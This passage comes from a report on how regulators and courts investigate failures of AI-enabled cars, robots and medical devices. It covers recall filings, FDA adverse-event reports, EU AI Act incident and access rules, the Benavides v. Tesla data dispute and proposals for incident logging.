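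NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars entered construction zones by driving past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered construction zones by driving between the cones. A car might fail to recognise a zone, or it might recognise the zone but give it too little weight. These are different faults, and the filing doesn't specify which one affected each car. The remedy addresses both, which is reasonable for a repair but means it can't be used to find out which fault was responsible.

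Avride's robotaxis carry passengers in Dallas through Uber's app, with an operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 16 crashes (*Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026). The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, or hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. Avride's recall in August covers only the sideways manoeuvres, so it does not establish whether the other crashes had the same cause.

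In the cause field of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride attributes the condition to "scenario-dependent constraints" that may cause the software to carry out inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". This rules out a planner acting with low confidence, but it does not identify the scenarios or the stage that went wrong, and it gives no information about the software's training.

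Avride's repair is also a poor test of its diagnosis, because the company released the repair months before it made the diagnosis. It identified the condition in August by reviewing the incidents together with near misses and times when the software had disengaged. It then concluded that updates released between January and March had already resolved the condition. A fall in the number of bad lane changes after the updates would still be evidence that they worked, but the filing contains no such figures.

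One of the changes stops the car from changing lanes when the software identifies a potential conflict with other traffic. This safeguard can work even if nobody knows why the planner chose a bad manoeuvre. But it would fail if the car moved over because it had not detected the vehicle in the next lane, since the software would then have no conflict to identify. Avride's filing does not rule that out. Investigators could check by replaying the crashes to see whether the other vehicle was in the list of detected objects before the car began to move over.

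## What regulators are told and what they can demand

NHTSA learned about the priority rule in Waymo's software and about Avride's inaccurate manoeuvres from the companies' own filings. Other regulators depend on manufacturers in much the same way. They receive an incident report, usually a short one, and then decide whether to demand more information.

### Adverse event reports on medical devices

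The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report when one of their medical devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or 5 if the event calls for action to prevent substantial harm to the public. The report classifies the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. It has fields for a description in ordinary language and for details such as the date, the place and the occupation of the person who noticed the problem, but none for the input a model received or the output it produced.

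*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices containing AI. Every report omitted the place, 32% omitted the date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% omitted the date and 13% omitted the occupation. Some manufacturers had tried to find out more, but the user refused to help or never replied.

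The classification could also mislead. Only two of the reports concerned deaths, both of people who used a blood glucose monitor, and neither description linked the death to the monitor. In another case, software for analysing heart scans gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a new scan showed that the result was wrong. The report was classified as an injury, although the manufacturer investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues suggest an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would make the reports more reliable, but few investigations would be finished within 30 days, so regulators would probably need a quick notice first and the findings later.

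Some model errors can't be detected from a single report. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. Even with a well-calibrated model, this would happen for about one in five patients given that score. If only 30 of 100 patients with that score had the disease, the model would clearly be faulty, but someone would have to collect the 100 results to notice.

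The number of reports is also a poor guide to how risky a device is. The glucose monitor and a product that identifies microbes account for nearly two-thirds of the 943 reports. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often people use each device. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases an emergency alert had failed to reach the staff.

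*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for just 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023. This may be partly because doctors who find a model unhelpful ignore it and report nothing. When problems are reported, the standard codes for device problems do not help to isolate the model. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used an international scheme with 27 main categories, one of which covers all software problems, so a model that misreads a scan falls in the same category as a screen that freezes.

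In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices that the FDA lists as using AI. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may include model errors that the people who filed them mistook for something else. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each. Medtronic may well be right, but nobody could confirm it from the reports.

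### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. In about the three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters has counted at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events since then. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 patients from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

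Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff claims that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" and that there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and either the system or its AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the evidence secret. The cases were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

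The increase from 8 reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI caused the injuries. Surgeons may have used the system much more often after 2021, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one event.

The alleged errors also do not correspond directly to what the AI is supposed to do. Acclarent described a feature that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The instrument's position on the screen depends on the tracking equipment and on how well the software has aligned the scan with the patient's head. If the alignment is 3 millimetres out, the position will be wrong however good the model is. A surgeon may also wrongly believe the instrument is somewhere safe if the tracking is right but the model has mislabelled an artery. A surgeon could describe either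 event as the system getting the location wrong.

Investigators could tell them apart using the recorded instrument positions, the alignment data, the model's labels and a scan taken after the operation. They would also need to know which software version was running and whether the surgeon was using the AI feature. An adverse event report can be complete without any of this information.

Even with better reports, the FDA would need people who can analyse them. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep pace with AI devices after losing staff. A unit that specialised in testing the devices' models lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, said it was trying to increase its capacity.

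### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, which reproduces the text, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, directly or indirectly. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone died, but the first report may be incomplete.

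The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for products that update themselves overnight. However, the provider only has to inform the authorities of the change, and Article 73 does not expressly require it to keep a copy of the old version.

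The Commission published draft guidance with a report template in September 2025 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). The guidance covers how to assess whether an AI system caused an incident, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The page still listed the guidance as a draft after the Act changed in July 2026.

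That change, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, further limited how the Act applies to most of the products discussed here. Cars and aircraft were already outside Articles 73 and 74 because they have their own approval laws. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that machinery, which includes warehouse robots, is now outside those articles too. Medical devices remain within the Act, but their providers will use Article 73 only to report infringements of fundamental rights. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that they report harm to health under medical device law. Article 73 will therefore apply in full to a much smaller group of products, such as some toys and lifts.

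For those, the duties have moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to another law firm, Cooley. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, late national oversight bodies and a heavier compliance burden than expected. A product model already on sale by the new date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Whether retraining a network counts as a significant change could decide whether its maker has to report incidents at all.

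### Documents, data and source code

Under Article 74(12), a provider must give authorities full access to its documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it for their work. In the case of the crouching worker, this would let an inspector count the crouching people in the training set, if the Act still covered the robot. Access to source code is harder to get. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act. Tests based on the provider's data and documents must also have failed to settle the matter.

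Neither paragraph mentions the trained weights, although the code reveals little about a network's behaviour without them. Annex VII of the Act does cover them. It lets the bodies that assess some products before sale demand access to an AI system's trained models, "including its relevant parameters", as a last resort. An authority could argue that weights count as documentation or code, but a provider could argue from Annex VII that lawmakers named the weights when they meant to include them.

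Warehouse robots remain subject to the EU's general rules on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020. Article 14 lets authorities demand technical data, including access to embedded software when they need it to check compliance. They can also buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. An inspector could extract a robot's weights this way, which would give white-box access to the model but not to its training data. Because these powers exist to check legal compliance, an authority that finds a robot compliant may have no grounds to keep investigating why it hit someone.

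### Crash reports and investigators in the United States and Britain

A standing NHTSA order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes. They fill in a form with details such as speed, weather, injuries and which kinds of recorded data exist, and include a written account of the crash. The form has no field for what the software detected, predicted or planned. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the written account confidential, so the public may learn little beyond the fact that a crash happened.

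The 30-second rule requires a company to report a crash even if it believes the software had nothing to do with it. Under Article 73, by contrast, reporting depends on whether the provider thinks its system was involved, and the provider may be wrong when nobody understands the failure yet.

If the reports show a pattern, NHTSA can open an inquiry and require the company to answer specific questions, as it did with Waymo over the school buses. It can fine a company that does not answer. It may ask why the software made a decision, but the company can only report what its engineers have worked out.

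The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but it also relies on manufacturers that join its investigations as parties. In Tempe, Uber supplied the playback of the sensor data and explained the rules in its software. But in April 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for releasing information about the crash without the board's approval. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. Removing a party protects the investigation from selective publicity, but the board may lose the help of the people who know the software best.

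Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a similar role. Part 3 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to reduce future risks, without assigning blame or liability. They can enter premises, take away vehicles and other evidence, and require people to provide information. The Act also makes it a crime for the company responsible for an automated vehicle to give the government false safety information or withhold safety information from it. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how the inspectors' powers work in practice.

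### Access without a duty to explain

| Power | What the company has to provide | Does it have to explain the model's output? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | A description of the event and any findings | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 (products from August 2028) | A report, an investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 74 (products from August 2028) | Documents and data sets, and source code as a last resort | No |
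| NHTSA crash reports | A form and a written account | No |
| NHTSA inquiries | Answers to the agency's questions | If asked, as far as it knows |
| NTSB investigations | Evidence, and usually the help of its engineers | The board looks for the cause itself |
| British inspectors | Evidence and information | As far as its staff know |

A company could comply with all of these requirements without being able to explain why its detector gave a worker a score of 0.6. An authority that receives a million training images and the code has the materials for an investigation, but it still has to rerun, probe and retrain the model itself or find someone who can.

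The AI Act's new Article 75a goes further by letting the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" their AI systems. But this power covers only systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. The Act expressly excludes AI in regulated products such as machines, cars and medical devices from the first group, so the EU can order an explanation of a chatbot more easily than one of a robot that has injured someone.

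Extending that power to products would help where engineers know the answer but have not shared it. It would help less where nobody knows, because a company ordered to explain could submit a heat map or a plausible statement without knowing the cause. An order to run a specific test, such as replaying the frames with the threshold at 0.5 while an inspector watches, would be harder to satisfy that way.

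### The collision snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked truck and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes the dispute over the car's data.

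Within moments of the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", including what its cameras had detected, and Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot and media computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and said the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data on the day of the visit.

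For years, Tesla told the claimants that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the claimants recovered both computers from the police and brought in a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because starting it could trigger a software update and overwrite the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

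A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the claimants had spent on retrieving it.

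The data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and planned a path straight through the truck. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that the recording proved the driver would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The claimants argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The two arguments are compatible, since an attentive driver could have seen the end of the road long before the car detected the truck. The recording rules out the simplest explanation, that the car never detected anyone, but it does not show why the software planned a path through an object it had detected.

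In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company's share of the damages was $243 million. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably influenced the verdict significantly. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 because the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a business coalition has urged the appeals court to reject what it considers a new duty to fit non-standard safety features.

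The claimants got the evidence because the police had kept the computer for five years and a specialist could read it. The hacker said that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### When a European court can presume a defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, changes what happens when a manufacturer does not produce evidence. It treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

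If the warehouse worker sues the robot's manufacturer, Article 9 first requires him to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, which the ceiling video would probably do. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence, such as the logged scores and the threshold. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand. This requirement is closer to a duty to explain than anything in Article 74, but it covers only existing evidence, so the manufacturer would not have to find out why the score was low.

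Article 10 lists three situations in which the court must presume that the product was defective:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks logging the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

Under a further rule, if the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult for the worker to prove, even though he has the evidence, he only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it. The preamble adds that he does not have to explain how the AI works or why it makes his case hard to prove.

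The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to investigate. If it cannot explain the score of 0.6, it may lose. Manufacturers can object that a company might then have to pay because its product is complicated rather than defective. The requirement to show that a defect is likely partly answers this objection. The directive also creates a risk for investigators, because a company that has to rebut a presumption has a strong incentive to pick the most favourable explanation, the problem Bordt and colleagues described.

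The disclosure rules also cover only evidence the company has. In a case like Benavides, a European court could have presumed a defect if Tesla had failed to hand over a snapshot on its servers. But if a manufacturer recorded very little, and no law required more, it has little to disclose.

### What to report and what to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes what incident reports should contain and what information developers should keep in case investigators ask for it. It covers software agents that browse the web or write code, and divides the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training data, come from development. Contextual factors, such as a misleading web page, come from the situation. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action, which correspond roughly to the perception, prediction, planning and control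 stages of a self-driving car's software.

The paper gives an example of why such detail matters. Two crashes of the same automated vehicle caused similar harm, one after unexpected braking and the other after the software misidentified a stop sign. A database without details of the circumstances could list them under the same cause, even though engineers would have to fix different faults.

Much of the proposal would suit physical products, with some changes:

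| Proposal for software agents | Equivalent for a robot or car |
|---|---|
| Report the exact model and system version | The same, with a fingerprint of the weights |
| Report settings such as random seeds | The same, with the processor type and sensor calibration |
| Report a redacted activity log | Detected objects, plans and commands around the incident, with faces blurred |
| Keep complete inputs and outputs for each component | Sensor data and the output of each stage, for a limited time |
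| Keep a log of changes to training data, methods and code | The same, with changes to maps and hardware |
| Describe the tools the agent used, and their errors | Actuators, maps and any remote assistant |
| Give investigators secure access to the model | The same, on the product's own computer |

The log of changes may be the most useful item. Waymo's account of the school bus fault depended on knowing which release had changed the predictions. An investigator with such a log could at least check what had changed before the first failure. The item on an agent's written reasoning applies only to products whose models write out their reasoning, and according to the paper, that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The proposal does not cover physical evidence such as worn brakes or a dirty lens.

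The paper's advice on how long to keep data is the hardest part to apply to embedded systems. It recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation requires it, and cites a company that keeps the inputs and outputs of its language models for 30 days. In 30 days, a car with eight cameras that drives eight hours a day would produce about 7 terabytes of compressed video but only about 28 gigabytes of object lists. A manufacturer could reasonably keep the object lists for a month and save video only from just before and after a trigger.

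### Secrecy, security and cost

Manufacturers have legitimate reasons for limiting access. Weights and training data are expensive to produce, and a competitor who obtained them could copy the product. An attacker with the weights could search for small changes to a road sign that would fool the detector. The locks that kept the hacker out of newer Teslas presumably also keep out people who intend harm. Privacy is another reason, because camera recordings may show passers-by or the inside of a patient's body.

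These arguments are stronger against publication than against giving an investigator access. Article 74 already requires authorities to maintain confidentiality, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that investigators could examine a model on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. The weights would then never leave the company. Investigators would still need a fingerprint recorded before the incident to confirm that they were testing the right version.

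However, confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the result. NHTSA's public notice on Waymo omitted the total number of school bus incidents, and Cruise's published analysis had whole pages blacked out. A company could often release the facts that settle a dispute while keeping its designs secret. For example, the number of incidents per thousand encounters with a school bus reveals very little about how the software works.

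The argument about cost is strongest against reports that nobody can use. Babic and colleagues accept that some current reporting may burden manufacturers unnecessarily, because it describes the kinds of malfunction that mattered for older devices. They propose quarterly updates on significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. These updates would add work for manufacturers, but they would alert regulators before anyone was hurt that a model was drifting away from the conditions it was trained for.
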